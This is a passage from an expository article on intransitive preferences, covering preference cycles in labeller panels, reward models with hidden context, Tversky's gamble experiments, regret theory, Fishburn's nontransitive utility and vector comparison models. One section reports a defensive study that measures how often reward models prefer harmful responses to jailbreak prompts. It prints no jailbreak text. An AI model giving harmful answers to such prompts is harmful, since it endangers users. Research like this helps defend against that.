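The triangle inequality also rules out some preferences with no cycle. In the earlier example of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which exceeds 2, so no mixture of rankings can match the probabilities. For the snack choices that Si reanalysed, the sum is 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81, which is consistent with Si's finding that differences in taste explain those choices well.

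*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, which applies these conditions to language models, notes that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the mixture model implies the other. Moderate stochastic transitivity does imply the triangle inequality. If $p_{AC}$ is at least the smaller of $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$, then $p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC}$ is at most the larger of the two, and so at most one.

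For up to five options, a preference matrix comes from some mixture of rankings if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle inequality, so the model is easy to test on people. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes an experiment in which people chose between pairs of five items, up to 15 times per pair. Participants with damage to this part of the frontal lobe changed their minds a lot, but in a way that a mixture of consistent rankings could explain.

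With six options, the triangle inequalities are no longer enough to guarantee that some mixture of rankings produces the matrix. Suppose the options are A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3, each B always beats the As with a different number, and every other comparison is even. All the triangle inequalities hold. (The tightest case is B1 over B2, B2 over A1 and A1 over B1, at 1/2, 1 and 1/2.) But no ranking can put both A1 above B1 and A2 above B2. B1 must be above A2 and B2 above A1, so the ranking would run A1, B1, A2, B2 and back to A1. The same is true of any two such pairs, so each ranking can put at most one A above the B with the same number. The probabilities that A1 beats B1, A2 beats B2 and A3 beats B3 can therefore add up to at most 1, but here each is 1/2, so they add up to 3/2.

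The full list of conditions quickly becomes unmanageable as options are added. Davis-Stober and colleagues report that, as far as they know, nobody has a complete list for more than seven options. Eight options have only 40,320 rankings, but the shortest possible list has at least 488,602,996 inequalities. The researchers avoid the list by treating each ranking as a path through a network. In one such network, each path adds options one at a time, best first, and passes through the sets of options placed so far. With eight options, this network has 256 sets and 1,024 steps between them. A computer can then check whether some flow of probability through the network produces the observed preferences.

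### How likely a cycle is

Cycles are possible but may not be common. For three responses, a population is a mix of the six possible rankings. Liu and colleagues drew mixes at random, with all mixes equally likely, and found that about 6% gave a cycle. Real populations are not random mixes, however. Cycles should be rarer if most people agree about which answers are good, and could be more common if people split into groups like Condorcet's.

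If a fixed panel of labellers ranks responses at random, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Suppose there are three labellers. For any three responses, the majorities form a cycle only if the labellers hold Condorcet's three rankings, one each, or the reverses of those three. That covers 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in 18. Divide 300 responses into 100 separate triples. The rankings within different triples are independent, so the chance that none of the triples has a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, about 0.3%. The chance of no cycle among all 300 responses is even lower, because cycles can also form between responses in different triples.

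Liu and colleagues prove that, for three or more labellers, the chance of no cycle falls exponentially as responses are added. They extend this result beyond random rankings to what they call the Luce model, in which each response $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$. A labeller chooses a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then chooses a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Cycles still become nearly certain if the weights stay between two fixed positive limits. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences.

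That conclusion holds for the panel but not for the population that it comes from. Liu and colleagues show that the Luce model is equivalent to a race in which response $i$ finishes after an independent random time $U_i$, with an exponential distribution of rate $\lambda_i$, and labellers rank the responses in order of finishing. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
p_{ij} = P(U_i < U_j) &= \int_0^\infty \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t}\, e^{-\lambda_j t}\, dt = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j} \\
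&= \sigma(\log \lambda_i - \log \lambda_j)
\end{aligned}$$

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model with scores $r_i = \log \lambda_i$. The population's preferences have no cycles, and a reward model can match all of its preference probabilities. Cycles appear in a small panel's majority preferences because the panel is an imperfect sample of the population. As the number of responses grows and their weights stay within a fixed range, more pairs are nearly tied, and the panel's majority often disagrees with the population's on those pairs.

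With weights of 9, 3 and 1, for example, a panel of three labellers produces a cycle 0.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% when the weights are equal. Adding labellers makes these cycles disappear if the weights are all different and the number of responses is fixed, but it makes the cycle clearer in a population like Condorcet's.

The same distinction applies to Condorcet winners. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance that a panel has one tends to zero as the number of responses, $n$, grows, at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ for three labellers. This holds even if one response has a larger weight than the rest and is therefore the population's Condorcet winner. A developer who wants to satisfy these particular labellers should care about the panel's cycles, but labellers usually stand in for a wider public. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that labellers in practice rank only a few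 responses, whereas their theorem concerns very large numbers of them.

### Training one reward model on several groups

Developers usually train a reward model on everybody's comparisons pooled together, without including who made each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the annotator followed. If every response has a definite value in each context, and no two responses tie within a context, the resulting model of choice is a random utility model with contexts in place of people.

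By Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem from the previous section, a single reward model trained on such data ranks responses by Borda count, or average win rate. They illustrate the risk with a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

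Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and rank four topics in the order essays, deadlines, grant, campus visits. The other 20% put the grant first and keep the rest in the same order.

| Topic | Rivals beaten, high income | Rivals beaten, low income | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 3 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Deadlines | 2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 3 | 0.47 |
| Campus visits | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

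The reward model ranks the grant third. Suppose each topic's value to a user equals the number of rivals it beats, except that the grant is worth 20 to low-income users. The grant's average value is then $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 20 = 4.8$, well above 2.8 for essays. If the grant is worth only 3 to those users, its average is 1.4 and essays have the highest average. Users make the same choices in both cases, so no method can find the topic with the highest average value from these comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this more generally.

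Borda count gives the grant credit for beating three rivals among low-income users, but not for how much it matters to them. This can harm a minority with a lot at stake, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

Some hidden context is harmless. If the variation in each response's value is independent and has the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks responses by their average value. Ordinary inattention might produce this kind of variation. The grant breaks the same-distribution condition, because people disagree about it much more than about the other topics.

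### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. The model is still trained on ordinary comparisons, without labels for the hidden context. They test two forms. One predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and assumes a normal distribution:

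$$p_{ij} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + s_j^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The other form, called categorical, predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. To compare two responses, it draws a score for each independently and picks the one with the higher score.

The normal form cannot represent a cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins and the spread affects only how confident the prediction is. The categorical form can represent some cycles. Suppose A's score is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Each comparison then has nine equally likely pairs of scores. A beats B in five of its nine, B beats C in five and C beats A in five.

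Neither form fully models the groups, though, because both leave out which people gave which scores. In Condorcet's population, a third of people rank each response first, a third rank it second and a third rank it last. All three responses therefore have the same distribution of ranks, and independent draws from it would make every comparison even. The cycle depends on the people who like A best also liking C least, and separate distributions don't record that link.

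Siththaranjan and colleagues mainly want to detect disagreement and use it to avoid risky answers. They tested the method on a dataset in which half of the comparisons asked which response was more helpful and half asked which was more harmless. The training data did not include which question each annotator had answered. In the version with normally distributed scores, differences in average score between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on helpfulness alone, 77% after training on harmlessness alone and 53% after training on the combined data. The drop suggests that the method detected that information was missing from the combined data.

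They then tested the model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the model preferred a harmful response to a safe one. They scored responses by either the mean of the predicted distribution or its lowest 1%. Using the lowest 1% penalises responses that look good by one standard and bad by another.

| Trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
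|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal form, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal form, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical form, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical form, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the cautious scoring, since both forms did worse than the ordinary reward model when they used the mean. Cautious scoring also lowers accuracy by about two percentage points relative to the ordinary model. The table shows which response the preference model scores higher, so it is only indirect evidence about a chatbot trained with that model. Once the developer reduces each distribution to one cautious score, the final ranking again has no cycles.

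### Several orderings in language models' own choices

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models directly. Their subjects are seven language models, although they also fit one set of human votes for comparison. Each language model compared 50 items in each of four tasks: picking the funnier joke, the more populous US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on such dilemmas. Each language model saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

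Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one score per item, with the same kind of random noise for every item, could explain the choices. If so, preferences would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so they measured how far each model fell short of this on average across triples of items. Random sampling alone would cause some shortfall. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve predicting each preference probability from the difference between the items' average win rates, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The observed shortfall was larger than expected in nearly every case, and this remained true when they analyzed each wording and order separately.

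A model with a single ordering can also violate strong transitivity if some pairs are harder to compare than others, so rejecting this hypothesis does not establish that a model has several orderings. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, failed the test on the moral dilemmas, but fitting the mixture model there gave only one ordering.

The mixture allows up to five orderings, each with its own probability of choosing at random. Chawla and colleagues measure the effective number of orderings, which is close to one if a single ordering accounts for nearly all choices. This number was above 1.5 in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task, though the fitting procedure did not converge properly in four of those.

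A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 orderings on city populations, which have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering put Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two smaller ones put it third. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about particular facts, but they interpret the different orderings on the moral dilemmas as distinct ethical views. In the human votes, the largest component (59%) tended to protect children and pregnant women, while another (26%) protected people such as doctors and executives at their expense.

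Chawla and colleagues tested prediction by hiding all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time. The mixture usually predicted these as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry model, even when the single model could also choose at random. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and cities. The researchers attribute the small gains to the fits having nearly one ordering, but they counted more than one ordering for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities. So finding extra orderings did not reliably improve predictions.

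It is also hard to know whether the fitted orderings are the right ones. In simulations, Chawla and colleagues recovered up to four orderings well, but did worse with five or when most choices were random. They also note that correlated noise could look like several orderings. Their method uses only the number of wins for each pair, which many mixtures can explain because five options have only ten pairwise probabilities but 120 possible rankings. Data on choices from larger sets would help, but Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that as the number of options grows, any linearly independent set of rankings is a vanishingly small fraction of all rankings. When rankings are not linearly independent, different mixes of them can produce the same choices.

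With human data, developers can learn more by recording which choices come from the same person. Two populations described earlier both have 50% in every cell of the preference matrix. In one, all six rankings are equally common, and only a third of the people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C. The other is split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, so everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C.

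## Tversky's gambles and utility theories that permit cycles

A mixture of consistent rankings can describe one person as well as a group, if that person's ranking changes between choices. Psychologists have also asked whether one person can hold a cyclic preference at a single moment. The best-known evidence comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky designed choices to produce cycles and selected people who seemed likely to show them, so he was not trying to measure how common cycles are.

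### The five gambles

Each gamble paid a sum of money with some probability and nothing otherwise:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff (dollars) | Expected value (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | 4.75 | 1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | 4.50 | 1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | 4.25 | 1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | 4.00 | 1.83 |

Each card showed a gamble's payoff as a number and its chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so people could not calculate expected values exactly. From one gamble to the next, the payoff fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1/24, an increase that is hard to see on a disc.

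Tversky expected some people to follow a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. They would choose the gamble with the better chance of winning if the two chances differed by more than some threshold, and otherwise the one with the larger payoff. Someone with a threshold of 2/24 prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, because each difference in probability is too small to count. But the small differences add up to 4/24 between a and e, so the same person prefers e to a. The rule can be sensible when a measurement is imprecise. Tversky gives the example of an employer who hires the more intelligent applicant unless the two IQ scores are within three points of each other, and then hires the more experienced one.

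Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, where they chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between a and e. Tversky kept the eight who preferred the larger payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. They returned once a week for five weeks and made 20 choices for each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. At the end of a session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

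One participant made these choices:

| Row chosen over column | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| b | | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| c | | | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| d | | | | 0.85 |

A threshold of 2/24 correctly predicts this person's more frequent choice in all ten pairs. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the violations were significant by his statistical test for five of them. In an interview afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the participant answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

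The cycles depended on the choice of gambles. Tversky gave the selection test to 36 other students with three sets of gambles. Thirteen met the criterion with the original set, six with a set whose chances of winning were twice as far apart, and eight with a set whose payoffs differed by only ten cents.

In another experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and adjusted the applicants' scores to suit each person's apparent threshold. About 31% of the triples of applicants formed cycles. The best fit with transitive probabilities predicted 20%, and the best fit with the threshold rule predicted 30%.

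### Retesting the same eight people

Tversky compared how well choice probabilities could fit the data with and without requiring weak stochastic transitivity, and judged the difference using the standard chi-square distribution. That distribution is wrong here because the best transitive fit lies on the edge of the permitted region, with some probabilities at exactly one half. Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found a significant violation for only one of the eight participants.

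In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober's *Transitivity of Preferences* raised the more basic objection that a person whose ranking changes between occasions can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever holding a cyclic preference. In their example, a professor always meets a student at the nearer of two places but teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the professor's rankings of the places on those days are the three rankings in Condorcet's paradox.

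Regenwetter and colleagues instead used the triangle inequalities to test whether a mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the choices. Six of Tversky's participants violated at least one inequality, but the violation was statistically significant for only one participant.

The participant in the table above illustrates why. The five steps of the cycle, from a over b to e over a, have probabilities of 0.75, 0.85, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.85, which add up to 4.10. The limit for a mixture of rankings is 4, and with 20 choices per pair, chance could easily explain the extra 0.10. The participant with the significant violation chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time and e over a 75% of the time. These add up to 2.35, above the limit of 2 for three steps.

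Regenwetter and colleagues then ran the experiment on 18 students without selecting them first. They raised the payoffs to between $22.40 and $28.00 to allow for inflation, and added one set of gambles with equal expected values and another with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Each student again made 20 choices per pair. One student significantly violated the mixture model on both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did on the gambles for other prizes. They also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled many people's choices and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level.

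More recent analyses favour Tversky's conclusion somewhat more. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two models. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, report these results alongside the earlier ones and their own corrected test. All the figures below refer to the same eight people:

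| Analysis | Against weak stochastic transitivity | Against a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, original test | 5 | |
| Iverson and Falmagne, corrected test | 1 | |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, Bayes factors | 6 | 3 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, newer corrected test | 3 | |

The results for the mixture model are compatible because a significance test rejects the model only if the data would be very surprising under it, whereas a Bayes factor can favour a competing model that predicts the data better, even when neither is implausible. Across Tversky's experiment and four replications, Ranyard and colleagues report strong Bayesian evidence against the mixture model for about a quarter of participants. That figure probably overstates how common such preferences are, because researchers chose the gambles, and sometimes the participants, to produce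 cycles.

### Choice patterns and response times

People can also pass the mixture test even when their preferences are cyclic. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, imagines someone who compares A, B and C 100 times. On 66 occasions this person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and on the other 34 all three preferences are reversed. Every set of three choices is a cycle, but the overall proportion for each of the three preferences is 0.66, which a mixture of rankings can produce.

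Birnbaum therefore recommends recording which choices a person makes together in one round of comparisons. The test used by Regenwetter and colleagues treats every choice as an independent draw from the person's rankings. Birnbaum found that for 15 of the 18 participants in their study, choices tended to agree more between rounds that were closer together in time, which suggests that rankings persist for a while and change gradually.

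In Birnbaum's own model, a person has fixed preferences during a round but makes occasional mistakes. If people see the same pair twice in a round and the chance of a mistake is $e$, their answers differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, so if 18% of repeated answers differ, the error rate is 10%. Once we know the error rates, we can use the frequencies of different choice patterns to estimate how many people have each set of true preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, tested 327 people on gambles like Tversky's, but with prizes 100 times larger. They estimated that about 1% had truly cyclic preferences among three of the gambles.

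Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence for cycles is weak, but points to one of their 18 participants as a possible exception. Among four of the five gambles, this person chose the larger payoff in neighbouring pairs 80%, 85% and 90% of the time, but chose the better chance of winning 80% of the time when comparing the two extremes. The four-step cycle appeared in 12 of 20 rounds. If each choice were an independent draw from a mixture of rankings, the cycle would appear in at most 32% of rounds on average, and the chance of seeing it 12 or more times would be 0.8%. But with 18 participants and five ways to choose four gambles from five, one result like this could be a coincidence.

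Birnbaum also doubts that people who show cycles follow the threshold rule, because people combine probabilities and payoffs in ways that the rule doesn't allow. The cycles may instead arise because two nearly equal discs sometimes look identical, so people treat the chances as equal and choose the gamble with the higher payoff.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate preferences from mistakes. People take longer over close decisions and make more mistakes on them, so mistakes tend to be slow. Suppose someone chooses $x$ more often than $y$ within every time limit. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that this person's average strength of preference can't favour $y$, provided that random errors average to zero and stronger preferences produce faster choices.

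By this standard, a mixture of consistent rankings can't produce a clear preference at every step of a cycle, because the options' average utilities can't keep falling all the way around it. In Condorcet's example, whenever one ranking disagrees with the majority about a pair, it ranks one of the two options first and the other last. The minority choices should therefore be fast, so they would not count as mistakes under the test.

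Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to data from two earlier experiments on similar gambles, one with 60 people and one with 30. They looked at possible cycles for which the response times determined every preference. On average, 19% of these were real cycles in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller one. More than half of the people in the smaller experiment had at least one real cycle. These figures are hard to reconcile with the estimate of 1%, although Birnbaum and Gutierrez looked at only three gambles at a time. Sampling error may explain some of the cycles, because the proof concerns exact probabilities and the researchers had at most a few dozen choices per pair.

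### The additive difference model

A theory of cyclic preferences has to compare options directly, because giving each option its own score rules out cycles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe several such theories using a function $v(x,y)$ that is positive when a person prefers $x$ to $y$ and changes sign when the options are swapped. For a finite list of options, a table of values for $v$ can reproduce any tournament, so a theory is informative only if it restricts which tables are possible.

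Tversky proposed that people compare options one attribute at a time and add up the results:

$$v(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i\big(u_i(x_i) - u_i(y_i)\big)$$

Here $u_i(x_i)$ is the value of $x$ on attribute $i$, and $\phi_i$ is an increasing function that converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage. Reversing the difference reverses the advantage, so $\phi_i(-d) = -\phi_i(d)$. The threshold rule is a limiting case in which $\phi_i$ is zero for small differences in probability.

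If every $\phi_i$ is a straight line, the sum is just the difference between two total scores, so cycles are impossible. To see what happens otherwise, consider three flats with ratings for three attributes:

| Flat | Size | Location | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Flat A is two points better than B on size and one point worse on location and light. B is two points better than C on location, and C is two points better than A on light, and each is one point worse on the other two attributes. If every $\phi_i$ is the same linear function, the advantages and disadvantages cancel and all three flats tie. If large differences count more than proportionally, as with $\phi_i(d) = d^3$, then A beats B by $8 - 1 - 1 = 6$, and B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. If large differences count less than proportionally, the cycle reverses.

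Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, the model is transitive for all possible options only if every $\phi_i$ is a straight line. With two attributes, the functions can be curved, but they must have the same shape apart from a change of units, so $\phi_1(d) = \phi_2(td)$ for some positive $t$. Then $x$ is better when $\phi_2(td_1) > \phi_2(-d_2)$. Because $\phi_2$ is increasing, this means $td_1 + d_2 > 0$, which again compares two total scores. The threshold rule for gambles fails this condition because it ignores small differences in probability but not in payoff. With one attribute, the model is always transitive.

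Tversky's preference model applies an increasing function to $v(x,y)$ to get a probability. With three or more attributes, the model satisfies weak stochastic transitivity only if it also satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, because both require the functions applied to the attribute differences to be linear. It therefore can't represent milder inconsistencies, which violate only the strong condition, without also allowing cycles among some options.

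Unlike the threshold rule, the additive difference model can produce cycles even when people use all the information. Ranyard and colleagues compared simplified versions of the two explanations on Tversky's data and four replications. An additive difference model that allows violations of transitivity fitted significantly better than a threshold model for about a fifth of participants.

Tversky also predicted that presenting one option at a time would encourage people to give each option an overall value, while presenting one attribute at a time would encourage them to compare differences. Three experiments in *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) support this. People sometimes violated transitivity, but much less often when the display made it easy to judge each option as a whole.

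### Regret theory

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982. They assume that people who choose a gamble also care about what they would have received from the alternative. If a chosen gamble pays less than the other one would have, they feel regret, and if it pays more, they rejoice. Suppose the state of the world $s$ has probability $\pi_s$, and the two gambles would give utilities of $x_s$ and $y_s$ in that state. A person prefers $x$ when

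$$\sum_s \pi_s\, Q(x_s - y_s) > 0, \qquad Q(d) = d + R(d) - R(-d)$$

where $R(d)$ is the added pleasure or pain from a difference of $d$. Without regret, $Q(d) = d$ and the person maximises expected utility. Loomes and Sugden usually assume that large differences cause disproportionate regret, so that $Q(20) > 2Q(10)$.

This has the same form as the additive difference model, with states of the world as the attributes. The table of flats becomes three gambles if each column is an equally likely state and each point is worth ten dollars. Gamble A pays 20 dollars more than B in one state and 10 dollars less in each of the other two. A person who dislikes large regrets prefers A to B, and for the same reason prefers B to C and C to A. Each gamble has an equal chance of paying 10, 20 or 30 dollars, so anyone who considers only the chances of each payoff is indifferent between them.

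Loomes and colleagues reported cycles in experiments published in 1989 and 1991. Sopher and Gigliotti repeated the experiments and found that transitive preferences with random errors could explain the choices. But Regenwetter and colleagues note that this explanation needed some error rates above 25%, which is high for people who are supposed to have definite preferences.

### Fishburn's utility with two arguments

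The mathematician Peter Fishburn asked what remains of expected utility theory without transitivity. His answer, in *Nontransitive Measurable Utility* (1982), is a function $\phi(p,q)$ of two gambles, where $p$ is better when $\phi(p,q)$ is positive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace the form back to Germain Kreweras in 1961. The function is skew-symmetric, so $\phi(q,p) = -\phi(p,q)$, and bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the probabilities of each gamble. If $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the chances that the two gambles pay $x_i$ and $x_j$, then

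$$\phi(p,q) = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, q_j\, \phi(x_i, x_j)$$

A table of comparisons between guaranteed payoffs therefore determines every comparison between gambles. Regret theory gives the same formula when the two gambles are independent.

Fishburn starts with a set of gambles that includes every mix of its members. Write $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)r$ for a mix that runs gamble $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and gamble $r$ otherwise, with $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem uses three axioms:

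- **Continuity.** If a person prefers $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$, then they are indifferent between $q$ and some mix of $p$ and $r$.
- **Dominance.** If a person prefers $p$ to $q$ and likes $p$ at least as much as $r$, then they prefer $p$ to every mix of $q$ and $r$. The same holds with all these preferences reversed. If they are indifferent between $p$ and $q$ and between $p$ and $r$, they are also indifferent between $p$ and every mix of $q$ and $r$.
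- **Symmetry.** Suppose a person prefers $p$ to $q$, $q$ to $r$ and $p$ to $r$, and is indifferent between $q$ and an even mix of $p$ and $r$. Then they are indifferent between $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)r$ and $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q$ exactly when they are indifferent between $\alpha r + (1-\alpha)p$ and $\tfrac12 r + \tfrac12 q$.

Fishburn proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if a skew-symmetric bilinear function represents them. The function is unique except that we can multiply it by any positive number.

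Checking that the function satisfies the axioms is easy. Dominance holds because $\phi(p, \alpha q + (1-\alpha)r)$ is a weighted average of $\phi(p,q)$ and $\phi(p,r)$. Continuity holds because $\phi(\alpha p + (1-\alpha)r, q)$ changes steadily from negative to positive as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, so it equals zero somewhere. For symmetry, the indifference between $q$ and the even mix means $\phi(p,q) = \phi(q,r)$. If $s$ is this value and $t$ is $\phi(p,r)$, both indifferences in the axiom reduce to $\alpha s = (1-\alpha)(s+t)$. Constructing the function from the preferences is the harder part of the proof.

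None of the axioms requires transitivity. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, mixing both gambles with a third in the same proportion never changes which is better. Adding this axiom makes $\phi(p,q)$ the difference between two expected utilities, so preferences cannot cycle.

Here are three independent gambles for which a simple choice of $\phi$ produces a cycle:

| Gamble | Possible payoffs (dollars) | Expected value (dollars) |
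|---|---|---|
| A | 30 for certain | 30 |
| B | 50 with probability 0.6, 10 with probability 0.4 | 34 |
| C | 60 with probability 0.4, 20 with probability 0.6 | 36 |

Suppose a person simply prefers whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. Then $\phi(x_i,x_j)$ is 1 when $x_i$ is the larger payoff, −1 when it is the smaller and 0 when they are equal. B pays more than A with probability 0.6, so $\phi(B,A) = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. A pays more than C with probability 0.6, so $\phi(A,C) = 0.2$ as well. For C against B there are four combinations of payoffs:

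$$\begin{aligned}
\phi(C,B) = {} & (0.4)(0.6)\,\phi(60,50) + (0.4)(0.4)\,\phi(60,10) \\
& + (0.6)(0.6)\,\phi(20,50) + (0.6)(0.4)\,\phi(20,10) \\
= {} & 0.24 + 0.16 - 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.28
\end{aligned}$$

This person prefers B to A, A to C and C to B, even though they always prefer more money to less.

Other people could rank the same gambles consistently. Suppose the size of $\phi(x_i,x_j)$ is the difference between the payoffs, raised to some power $k$. With $k = 1$, the person maximises expected value and ranks the gambles C, B, A from best to worst. As $k$ falls towards zero, the size of a win matters less, and the person comes closer to choosing whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. They still prefer B to A and C to B, but they also prefer A to C once $0.6 \times 10^k > 0.4 \times 30^k$. This happens when $k$ is below about 0.37, and the three preferences then form a cycle.

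A person with this cycle has no favourite among the three gambles, although Fishburn's theory guarantees that some random mix of them is at least as good as every other mix.

### The money pump

The standard argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that they let other people take your money. Suppose someone has $x$ and prefers $y$ to $x$, $z$ to $y$ and $x$ to $z$. They should be willing to pay a small amount to exchange $x$ for $y$, then $y$ for $z$, then $z$ for $x$. They end up with $x$ again after paying three times, and a trader could repeat the process. Tversky adds that cyclic preferences make decisions arbitrary. If an employer with cyclic preferences compares applicants two at a time and keeps the winner, the order of the comparisons determines who gets the job.

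The main reply is that the argument assumes people consider each trade in isolation. Suppose this person knows that the trader will make exactly these three offers. They can predict that if they ever hold $z$, they will pay to get $x$ back. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with $x$, so they refuse it because they prefer $y$. They accept the first offer because they will then keep $y$, and they pay only once for something they prefer to what they had. This reply is less convincing if the offers come as a surprise. A person who remembers earlier trades could still refuse to complete the cycle, but then their preferences between pairs no longer fully determine what they do.

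Tversky doubted that cyclic choices are necessarily irrational. Comparing complicated options thoroughly takes effort, and a shortcut that ignores small differences may nearly always give good results. His experiments produced cycles because he designed the gambles to exploit the shortcut, and most choices people face are not set up this way. He describes one possible exception, in which a buyer adds accessories to a car costing 2,089 dollars. Each accessory seems worth its price, but together they raise the total to 2,593 dollars, and the buyer may then prefer the basic car.

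Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences*, argues that there is no single true theory of rationality, and that whether to assume transitivity should depend on what a model is for. Most of Tversky's participants thought people's preferences should be transitive, and Tversky cites evidence that people who discover their own cycles tend to change their choices. But one participant in the college admissions experiment, who at first blamed the cycles on a mistake, called the threshold rule "a reasonable way to make choices" once Tversky had explained it.

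## Vector comparison models and the number of dimensions they need

Regret theory and the additive difference model produce cycles by comparing options one attribute at a time, but a researcher has to choose the attributes. A vector comparison model learns them from people's choices. It gives each option a vector, which is a list of numbers, and uses a fixed formula to turn any two vectors into a preference score.

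Not every formula allows cycles. Suppose the model takes a weighted sum of each option's coordinates, using the same weights for every option, and subtracts one sum from the other. As Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, this is the Bradley–Terry model, because each sum is a single number. To represent a cycle, the formula has to multiply one option's coordinates by the other's.

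### Blades, chests and rotations

Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed a model of this kind in 2016, the blade-chest model. Each player in a game has a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for defence, and the preference score of $a$ over $b$ is

$$s_{ab} = a_{\text{blade}} \cdot b_{\text{chest}} - b_{\text{blade}} \cdot a_{\text{chest}} + \gamma_a - \gamma_b$$

The dots mean multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. Player $a$ does well if its blade matches $b$'s chest and $b$'s blade doesn't match $a$'s chest. Swapping the players flips the sign, as it should. $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, so the model reduces to Bradley–Terry when all the vectors are zero.

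Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, also describe a version based on distances, which replaces the products with

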